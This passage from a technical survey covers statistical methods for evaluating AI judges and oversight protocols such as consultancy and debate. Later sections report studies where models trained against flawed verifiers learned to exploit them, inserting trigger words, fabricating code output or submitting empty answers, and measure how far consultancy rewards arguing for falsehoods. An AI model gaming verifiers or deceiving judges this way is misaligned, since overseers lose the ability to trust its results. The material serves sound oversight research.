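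Newer models are not all overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question and tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro for the lowest Brier score, 0.103. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score from guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence each time. The models answered the questions themselves rather than judging someone else's answers, so Opus 4.6 might still be overconfident after reading a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

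### Scoring a judge over a range of pools

A developer who doesn't know what share of future answers will be correct could score a judge over a range of possible shares. Flores and colleagues propose this for medical predictions, where hospitals using the same model may have very different rates of a disease. They set a lower and an upper limit for the rate and a fixed ratio for how harmful the two kinds of error are. For each rate in the range, they adjust the model's probabilities with the odds formula, make the decision that these probabilities favor, and calculate the benefit. They then average the benefits, giving equal weight to equal steps in log-odds.

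The average has a fairly simple formula, a log loss that clips the adjusted probabilities at the limits of the range. Miscalibration beyond those limits doesn't add to the loss, because it can't change a decision at any base rate the developer expects. Averaging over uncertain costs as well requires much more complicated formulas, which Flores and colleagues leave to future work.

In an example applying the method to predictions of hospital deaths, the AUC was higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, which suggests that the model worked better for African American patients. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for them and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. The public dataset is too small to show whether this holds more widely.

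We can try a simple version on the Opus verdicts, treating both errors as equally bad and varying the share of correct answers from 30% to 90%. The middle column below uses the original verdicts. In the last column, the judge accepts an answer only if its adjusted probability of being correct is above 50%.

| | Average accuracy, original verdicts | Average accuracy, adjusted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
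| Answer-only | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Consultancy | 72.0% | 73.9% |
| Debate | 82.2% | 82.3% |

Without the adjustment, consultancy leads answer-only judging by almost 9 points, mainly because consultancy makes the judge more lenient, which helps over most of the range. The adjustment lets the answer-only judge become more lenient where most answers are correct, and consultancy's lead shrinks to about 2 points, which could easily be chance with only 119 answers. Debate stays more than 8 points ahead of consultancy. For comparison, ignoring the judge and accepting every answer when most were correct, and none otherwise, would average 69.6%.

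Researchers can therefore use the method with judges to compare protocols on the same answers, if they calibrate the judge separately under each protocol. This calculation used the same labels for calibration and scoring, which makes all three formats look slightly better than they are, so a real comparison should use separate labels for each step.

The odds formula is much less reliable for predicting how the judge will do on another model's answers. The medical version assumes that patients with a disease look much the same whether the disease is common or rare. That assumption would hold for a judge if someone removed correct answers from the pool at random. But the share of correct answers usually changes because a different model writes the answers, and stronger models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. A pool with 90% correct answers may then contain fewer wrong answers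 that are also more convincing, and the formula accounts only for there being fewer of them.

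## Can error rates measured under one protocol be reused under another?

A developer who wants to know how often a model is right may have thousands of verdicts from an AI judge but only a few hundred trusted labels. The judge's mistakes bias its acceptance rate, but simple algebra can correct for them if the developer knows the judge's TPR and FPR. Measuring these two rates requires trusted labels, so the developer may want to measure them once and reuse them for other models and protocols.

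### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Since J is TPR minus FPR, we can rewrite the earlier formula for the acceptance rate as

acceptance rate = FPR + share correct × J

and solve it for the unknown:

share correct = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) discusses the same formula under the name "adjusted classify and count" and traces it back to at least the 1960s.

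The example judge in the first section accepted 72% of answers, with an FPR of 30% and a J of 0.6. The correction gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.6, or 70%, which is the true share of correct answers. For this judge, the raw acceptance rate is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more are.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval is based on this variance:

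variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + s² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − s)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / J²

Here q is the acceptance rate on n unlabeled answers, s is the corrected share, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labeled correct and wrong answers. Verdicts are easy to collect, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The number of labeled answers then limits the precision.

The paper tested the interval in simulations with the same TPR and FPR as the example judge, 1,000 unlabeled answers and 200 labeled ones. At each of the 21 true shares tested, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. At all but a few of those shares, an ordinary interval around the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it.

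The formula also shows which labels are most useful. The interval is close to its shortest when

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (share rejected / share accepted) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

The paper suggests starting with about ten labels of each kind to get rough error rates. For the example judge, the rule would split 200 labels into about 80 wrong answers and 120 correct ones, which shortens the interval by only 2% compared with an even split. On a pool with 10% correct answers, it would use about 150 wrong answers and shorten the interval by 18%. A developer can choose answers this way only if someone has already labeled them.

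### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, corrects the acceptance rate without using the TPR or FPR. Suppose a judge accepts 73% of a very large pool of answers, and a developer labels a random sample of 200. Of these, 140 are correct (70%), and the judge accepts 144 (72%). The acceptance rate is 2 points too high in the sample, so PPI subtracts 2 points from the pool's 73% and estimates that 71% of the answers are correct.

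We get the same result by starting from the 70% in the sample and adding the 1 point by which the acceptance rate in the pool exceeds that in the sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives this difference an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = share correct in sample + λ × (acceptance in pool − acceptance in sample)

If the judge has the same error rates as before, 87.5% of the answers it accepts and 25% of those it rejects are correct. Each extra percentage point in the acceptance rate should therefore raise the estimate by the difference, 0.625 points, and 0.625 is the best λ when the pool is very large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction fits the same formula with λ = 1/J, if its error rates come from the same sample.

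| Method | λ | Estimate | Labels needed for a 95% interval 10 points wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 70.0% | about 320 |
| PPI++ | 0.625 | 70.6% | about 200 |
| PPI | 1 | 71.0% | about 245 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 71.7% | about 540 |

With this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs more labels than ignoring the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when the correction beats using labels alone. If TPR and TNR are equal, J must be above about 0.71 even on an evenly split pool, which is the best case for the correction. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

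Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples for any judge that is imperfect but better than chance. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When TPR and TNR were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

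They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 414 to 494 human votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. But the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

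Under label shift, Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas PPI needs labels from the new pool. Suppose the labels come from a pool with 50% correct answers. The example judge accepts 60% of that pool, so PPI would subtract 10 points from the judge's acceptance rate. On a new pool with 70% correct answers, the judge would accept 72%, and PPI would estimate 62%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly give 70%, because it relies only on TPR and FPR, which haven't changed.

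### Borrowing error rates from another protocol

Changing the protocol can change a judge's error rates. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Opus 4.5 judged the same 119 puzzle answers under three protocols. It accepted 55.5% without an argument, 85.7% after one-sided advocacy and 78.2% after debate. The true share of correct answers was 60.5% in all three cases. The table shows each acceptance rate corrected with the error rates from each protocol, using the counts reconstructed earlier.

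| Source of error rates | Answer-only verdicts | Consultancy verdicts | Debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 60.5% | 182% | 152% |
| Consultancy | −58% | 60.5% | 31% |
| Debate | 17% | 75% | 60.5% |

Each protocol's own rates give exactly 60.5% because they are calculated from the same verdicts they correct. Every other combination is wrong by at least 14 points.

Applying the answer-only rates to consultancy gives an estimated share of correct answers of (0.857 − 0.404) / 0.249, or 182%. The estimate exceeds 100% because consultancy's acceptance rate is 85.7%, while the answer-only TPR implies that even a pool of entirely correct answers should be accepted only 65% of the time. The estimate is impossible whenever the acceptance rate is above the borrowed TPR or below the borrowed FPR.

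Tasche gives two main reasons for impossible values: the error rates are inaccurate, or the change between the two datasets is more than a label shift. Since 85.7% is more than three standard errors above the measured TPR, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the change was more than a label shift.

The three results of 17%, 31% and 75% are more dangerous because they look plausible, so the errors can go unnoticed. PPI can go wrong in the same way. In answer-only judging, the acceptance rate was 5 points below the true share, and adding the same 5 points for consultancy would give an estimate of 91%.

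When both protocols judge the same answers, the error of the borrowed Rogan–Gladen correction is

error = change in acceptance rate / J from the borrowed rates

Reusing the answer-only error rates under consultancy produces an error of 122 points in the estimated base rate. Consultancy raised acceptance by 30.3 points, and at the answer-only J (TPR minus FPR) of 0.249, each extra point of leniency adds about 4 points to the estimate. J hardly differed between the two protocols, so a stable J doesn't show that error rates can be reused, which requires TPR and FPR each to stay the same.

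Reuse would have worked in some other pairings. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, consultancy barely changed the acceptance rate, so using answer-only error rates would have given an estimate of the share correct within half a point of the true value. But using consultancy's error rates to correct the same judge's verdicts after debate would have given about 52% instead of 73.7%.

A developer can partly check for this problem without labels by running both protocols on the same answers. The share of correct answers is the same for both, so a clear change in the acceptance rate means the error rates have changed. An unchanged acceptance rate is weaker evidence that the error rates are the same, because a higher TPR and a lower FPR can cancel out on one pool of answers but not on another.

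Switching protocols doesn't require new labels if the developer keeps the labeled answers. The labels describe the answers, so the developer can run the new protocol on the same answers and count the judge's errors again. For consultancy or debate, this means generating new arguments about each labeled answer. A new model's answers usually need new labels.

### Borrowing error rates from another model

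*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested the effect of using one set of judge error rates for two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The study measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an old one.

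On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of this lead with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw acceptance rates | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
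| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The shared correction treated Gemma's extra rejections as wrong answers, then divided the mistake by Qwen's J of 0.38. In general, if a model with share correct s gets another model's error rates, the bias is

bias = (s × difference in TPR + (1 − s) × difference in FPR) / J from the borrowed rates

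where each difference is the model's own rate minus the borrowed one. Separate error rates removed the misleading certainty, but Gemma's own J was only 0.09, so the interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, although its interval narrowly missed the true lead.

On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. This happened even though their J values, 0.40 and 0.52, were not clearly different. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave estimates further from the truth than the raw acceptance rates.

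A judge's error rates are specific to the protocol and the kind of answer being judged. Reusing them is safest when the judge, protocol and answering model stay the same and only the mix of correct and wrong answers changes, for example because someone deliberately added failures to the labeled set.

### High agreement is not enough

Many researchers check a judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this practice and released evalstats, a Python package that corrects nine common tests with PPI. A false positive here is a significant difference found between two conditions when none exists, which should happen only 5% of the time at the usual threshold.

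In simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. The false-positive rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes/no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

A likely reason is that close agreement means little random noise. If the judge slightly favors one condition, there is then less noise to hide the bias, and it shows up in the test as a real difference. Agreement averaged over all answers doesn't show whether the judge's errors are the same in each condition.

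Arawjo demonstrated the problem with 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. A panel of six models scored them, and its weighted kappa with human scores was 0.66 on a sample of 120 essays, 30 chosen at random from each topic. The panel's raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.47). The panel had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After correction with the 120 human scores, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random sets of human scores, and the difference was significant in 5% of them.

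### How many labels, and what if J is near zero?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly drawn human labels per condition, and evalstats reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. The tests need these minimums to work properly, but estimates from so few labels are still imprecise. Even with PPI++, the example judge needed about 200 labels for an interval 10 points wide.

Measuring error rates for later reuse can take more labels. To estimate a false positive rate near 40% to within 10 percentage points, we need about 92 labeled wrong answers. If 60.5% of the pool is correct, we have to label about 230 randomly chosen answers to get that many wrong ones, which is almost twice the number of puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set.

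To decide whether a judge is worth using, Arawjo estimates how many human labels the combined data are worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. For yes/no verdicts, ρ is the MCC. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about 1.5 labels. Arawjo also advises against using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

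Applied to the Opus judge, with 30 labels and 1,000 answers, the formula gives:

| Protocol | J | ρ² | 30 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 32 |
| Consultancy | 0.26 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Debate | 0.52 | 0.38 | 47 |

By this standard, the judge is too weak to help under the first two protocols but nearly good enough after debate.

If J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about the share correct. If J is close to zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a small and uncertain number. The correction used Gemma's own error rates on the biology questions and gave a 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy from 0% to 100%. PPI++ works better because its λ shrinks towards zero along with J, so its estimate is based almost entirely on the human labels. It estimated Gemma's accuracy at 80.7%, with an interval from 71.7% to 89.0%, and the true figure was 76.6%.

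More verdicts from such a judge won't help. The developer can label more answers by hand, or look for a stronger judge or a protocol that raises J. After changing the judge or protocol, the developer has to measure the error rates again.

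## How should the costs of errors decide the metric?

A developer who knows a judge's TPR and FPR still has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Rejecting a correct program may only mean asking for another one, while accepting a faulty program could put customers' data at risk. A metric that combines both kinds of error into one number gives each a weight, even if its user never chose the weights.

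### Expected cost

For a yes/no judge, the average cost of errors per answer is

expected cost = (share correct × miss rate × cost of a wrong rejection) + (share wrong × FPR × cost of a wrong acceptance)

The miss rate is the fraction of correct answers that the judge rejects, or 1 minus the TPR. The costs of the two errors affect which of two judges has the lower total cost only through their ratio, so we can set the cost of a wrong rejection to 1 and write r for the cost of a wrong acceptance.

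When r is 1, the expected cost is simply the share of verdicts that are wrong, so the cheapest judge is also the most accurate one. Accuracy therefore assumes equal costs, which Flores and colleagues consider unrealistic for most real decisions. Balanced accuracy gives the miss rate and the FPR equal weight. The expected cost does the same only if the share correct equals the share wrong times r, so balanced accuracy assumes that

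r = share correct / share wrong

Balanced accuracy weights a wrong acceptance nine times as heavily as a wrong rejection when 90% of the answers in the pool are correct, but a quarter as heavily when 20% are correct. Few developers would deliberately choose the second weighting.

The table shows the formula's results for the Opus verdicts on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using the counts from the section on accuracy. Each cost is the total for all 119 answers, in units of the cost of one wrong rejection.

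| | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Cost at r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 25 | 19 | 34.5 | 44 | 63 | 101 |
| Consultancy | 3 | 33 | 19.5 | 36 | 69 | 135 |
| Debate | 1 | 22 | 12 | 23 | 45 | 89 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 47 | 23.5 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Reject everything | 72 | 0 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Consultancy produces 22 fewer wrong rejections than answer-only judging but 14 more wrong acceptances. It is therefore better only if r, the harm of a wrong acceptance relative to a wrong rejection, is below 22/14, or about 1.6. Balanced accuracy implies an r of 72/47 on this pool, or about 1.5. This is just under the limit, so consultancy raised balanced accuracy by only 0.4 points. With so few puzzles, the true limit could plausibly be from about 0.8 to 3.

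The judge made fewer errors of both kinds after debate than after consultancy, so debate is better however the errors are weighted. Debate is also better than answer-only judging unless r, the harm of a wrong acceptance relative to that of a wrong rejection, is above eight. But well before r reaches eight, the developer would do better to reject every answer. After debate, the judge accepted 71 correct answers and 22 wrong ones, so accepting them is better than rejecting them only if r is below 71/22, or about 3.2. The same limit is 2.5 for answer-only judging and 2.1 for consultancy.

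If a judge gives calibrated probabilities, the developer should accept an answer when its probability of being correct is above r/(1 + r), which is 80% when r is 4. Answers accepted after debate were correct 76% of the time, so the judge's verdict alone doesn't justify accepting an answer. With a useful confidence score, the developer might still be able to identify some answers that are safe to accept.

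For any two judges that face a trade-off between the two errors, the ratio at which they cost the same is

break-even r = (share correct / share wrong) × (difference in TPR / difference in FPR)

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is strict with feedback on student code, is a better choice than a typical lenient judge only if passing on invalid feedback is more than about 5.3 times as harmful as discarding valid feedback. For Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge in the debate experiments, full debate beats answer-only judging only if r is below about 1.75.

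The protocol also costs money. Elasky and colleagues estimate that an Opus verdict costs $0.43 per puzzle without arguments and $1.55 with a full debate, not counting the cost of writing the answer. Over the whole set, debate cost about $133 more and avoided 21 errors, or roughly $6 per error. The shortened debate, which stops after the critic's opening statement, avoided 20 errors for about $40, or $2 per error.

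### When the costs are uncertain

Developers rarely know r exactly. The computer scientists Chris Drummond and Robert Holte proposed cost curves for this situation, which show how a classifier's expected cost changes over all cost ratios and class mixes at once. They combine the share correct and r into a single number:

w = share correct / (share correct + share wrong × r)

The expected cost, divided by the cost of getting every verdict wrong, is then

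normalized cost = w × miss rate + (1 − w) × FPR

This is a straight line when plotted against w, running from the judge's FPR at w = 0 to its miss rate at w = 1. Accepting everything and rejecting everything also give straight lines, and a judge is worth using only at values of w where its line is below both.

| | Cost at w = 0 (FPR) | Cost at w = 1 (miss rate) | Worth using when w is between |
|---|---|---|---|
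| Answer-only | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 and 0.63 |
| Consultancy | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.42 and 0.88 |
| Debate | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.32 and 0.97 |

The lines for answer-only judging and consultancy cross at a w of about 0.49. This matches the break-even share in the section on accuracy, because w equals the share of correct answers when both errors cost the same. When the costs are unequal, consultancy can cost more than answer-only judging even if most answers in the pool are correct. For example, if 80% are correct and r is 5, w is 0.44, which is below the crossing point, so answer-only judging costs less.

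A developer who is unsure of both the share correct and r only needs to know which side of the crossing w is on. Changing r moves w without changing the lines, but changing the share correct leaves the lines unchanged only under label shift.

Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models, expresses the same trade-off as a gain:

net benefit = (correct answers accepted − r × wrong answers accepted) / all answers

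Rejecting everything has a net benefit of zero. At an r of 2, the Opus judge has a net benefit of 0.08 without arguments, 0.03 after consultancy and 0.23 after debate. Using debate is therefore worth as much as accepting 23 correct answers and no wrong ones for every 100 judged. At an r of 4, all three net benefits are negative.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the acceptance threshold r/(1 + r) over the range of ratios that people consider reasonable. If one protocol has the highest net benefit throughout that range, people can choose it without agreeing on the exact costs. If the curves cross, the developer has to narrow the range or decide how likely each ratio is. Flores and colleagues average over class mixes in their own method, but they note that supporters of decision curves avoid averaging the curves into one number.

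### Verdicts as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, rewarding an answer makes a model more likely to give similar answers in future, so when a judge supplies the reward, its errors affect what the model learns. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong acceptances more harmful than wrong rejections here, because accepting flawed work rewards it. Wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of their 20 combinations of model pairing and format. But the researchers didn't train a model on these verdicts, and they chose F1 partly because it treats both kinds of error symmetrically, so their scores don't reflect the extra harm.

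*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion using a mathematical model of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method. In GRPO, the AI model being trained writes several answers to one problem, and a verifier, which can be a test suite or an AI judge, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

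Let s be the share of the model's answers to a problem that are correct, and let q be the share that the judge accepts. Correct answers earn an average reward equal to the TPR and wrong ones an average reward equal to the FPR. After GRPO's rescaling, the gap between them is J / √(q(1 − q)). In the simplest version of the analysis, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share correct changes at the rate

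ds/dt = η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × s²(1 − s)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, the share correct rises towards 100%, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. At a J of zero it stays where it is. A judge with a high FPR still trains the model in the right direction as long as its TPR is higher.

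J alone doesn't determine the speed. If we substitute the earlier formula for MCC, the equation becomes

ds/dt = η × MCC × (s(1 − s))^1.5

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, so a judge's MCC is its training speed relative to a perfect judge. For the Opus verdicts, MCC was 0.24 without arguments, 0.36 after consultancy and 0.61 after debate. If these error rates applied to every problem, a model would initially train about 1.5 times as fast with consultancy as without arguments, even though the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers after consultancy. Following Elasky and colleagues, we would expect those extra wrong acceptances to do harm.

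Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then randomly flipped some of the results to set the error rates. The table shows accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems.

| J | FPR | Miss rate | Problems solved after training |
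|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results changed direction at a J of zero, as predicted. But the runs were too short to show whether training with a J of 0.3 would eventually catch up with error-free training. The theory also predicts that it won't catch up if the developer penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, a common way to stabilize training. The share of correct answers then settles at a level that depends on J.

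At a J of 0.3, wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts the opposite, with faster progress when the judge never rejects a correct answer. The equation does fit the result for early training. When 12.8% of answers are correct, learning should be more than twice as fast with only wrong rejections as with only wrong acceptances. At 50% correct, the two should be equally fast, and above that, learning should be faster with only wrong acceptances. So even when errors are random, no fixed value of r describes their effect on training.

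Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate many random errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. Reversing 20% of groups (a J of 0.6) lowered the average test score by less than 1 point, although the 95% interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. They also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.70 with one of 4 billion, compared with 0.90 for real tests and 0.49 before training. Each judge had only one run, and the comparison doesn't show which judge errors caused the difference.

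### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

The equation assumes that every wrong answer to a problem has the same chance of being accepted and that this chance stays fixed during training. The experiments by Rad and colleagues met both conditions because the flips were random and occurred at constant rates. A real judge may instead make the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, and the model can learn to produce that feature.

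In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built different errors into an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong acceptances or rejections | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Long delay, then recovery |
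| Accepts answers close to the right number | Accuracy stops improving at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The verifier that rejected English started with a miss rate near 100%, but one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound reasoning. Once every answer earned a reward, the reward no longer pushed them to improve. When the verifier rewarded "python", the models wrote code and then made up the code's output.

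In the "python" run, J was never negative. The verifier accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 100% and J was 1 minus the FPR. J started close to 1 because few answers contained the word "python". The equation would have predicted steady progress, or at worst a standstill once the FPR reached 100%. That prediction fails because J averages over all wrong answers. Most of them got no reward, but one easily learned kind got as much as a correct answer.

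Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens for a verifier that never rejects correct answers. Training raises the acceptance rate, which tends to produce more correct answers, but it can also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy falls when the second effect is larger. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The average reward rises by a third, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 54% to 48%, and J falls from 0.87 to 0.38.

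The developer can't detect this from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. To detect it, the developer needs outside information about correctness, such as trusted labels for some accepted answers.

AI judges make errors that models can learn to exploit during training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. In one, the judge accepted the opening words of a solution without the solution itself, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, training against a yes/no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

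Not every repeated error leads to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, a preregistered 2026 experiment, trained code models on test suites that accepted some wrong programs. The rate of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat during training, and the models improved. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

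Rad and colleagues are right that a positive J is enough to make progress when errors are random, but the concern about wrong acceptances applies to errors that depend on the answer's content. Training rewards a model for avoiding whatever triggers wrong rejections, which tends to make them rarer, and for producing whatever triggers wrong acceptances, which can make them more common. A fixed r can't capture this, because the harm depends on how much the number of errors grows as well as on the cost of each one.

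Gupta and Joshi list as an open dispute whether to maximize J or precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. They attribute the advice to favor precision to Plesner and colleagues, who caution, however, that their tests with unequal error rates can't establish a general preference.

### The reward for arguing the truth

A protocol can also affect training through the arguments it rewards. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. They run the protocol on each question twice, telling the model to defend the right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the other. Its score in each run depends on the probability that the judge gives to the answer it defended. The agent score difference is

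agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after hearing the model defend it, and p_false is the probability it gives to the wrong answer after hearing the model defend that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

The logarithm becomes infinite when a judge reports a probability of zero, so the experiments use a version based on the Brier score. Its formula simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false). For yes/no verdicts, the average of p_true is the TPR and the average of p_false is the FPR, so the agent score difference is exactly 2J.

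Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues introduced the agent score difference because they think judge accuracy rewards the wrong protocols. Their example is an imaginary protocol, OpenTrust, in which the model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore be more than 90% accurate and could beat a weak judge that evaluates the arguments, even though OpenTrust provides no oversight. Its agent score difference is zero because the model would score the same whether it lied or told the truth.

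They compared several real protocols on 100 of these problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. The agents were two Claude 3.5 models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. Halving the agent score difference puts it on the same scale as J.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, no argument | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 0.61 |
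| Consultancy, judge asks questions (4 versions) | 0.28–0.37 | 0.14–0.18 |
| Debate (4 versions) | 1.37–1.42 | 0.68–0.71 |

Under consultancy, lying was rewarded almost as much as telling the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the conversation between judge and consultant, because a single argument without questions did far less damage. But the consultants were also told to convince the judge whether or not their answer was right, while the agents that gave a single argument used the debaters' prompt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the prompt.

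Debate's lead over the judge alone is much smaller, at 0.07 to 0.09 in J, and 100 problems is a small sample for measuring a difference of that size. More persuasive agents had larger score differences in debate but not in consultancy, although this trend comes from only five agent setups.

The method assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood behaves like one that has chosen to deceive. The experiment did not train a model, so it measures the incentive to lie but not how that incentive would affect a model's behavior. The average can also hide questions on which lying earns more reward than honesty, and a model could learn to lie on just those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases, since a single successful deception could matter more than many honest answers if it lets harmful code through.

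### How training changes the pool

Successful training increases the share of correct answers, so a judge's accuracy can change even if its TPR and TNR stay the same. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90% with an error-free verifier. Over that range, the accuracy of the example judge from the first section, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, would rise from 74% to 88%. The accuracy of a stricter judge, with a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 90%, would fall from 86% to 72%.

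The rewards also become more reliable. At the start, the example judge would accept 420 of every 1,000 answers, and 240 of those would be wrong. By the end, it would accept 840, and only 30 of those would be wrong.

Balanced accuracy would stay at 80% throughout, but the r it implies would rise from 0.25 to 9. A developer with a fixed r in mind should therefore calculate the expected cost directly.

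In practice, the judge's error rates are likely to change as well, because judges tend to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. Suppose the example judge's TNR falls from 70% to 20% while the share correct rises from 20% to 90%. Its accuracy would rise from 74% to 83%, even though its J would fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

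## How should a comparison of protocols be designed and reported?

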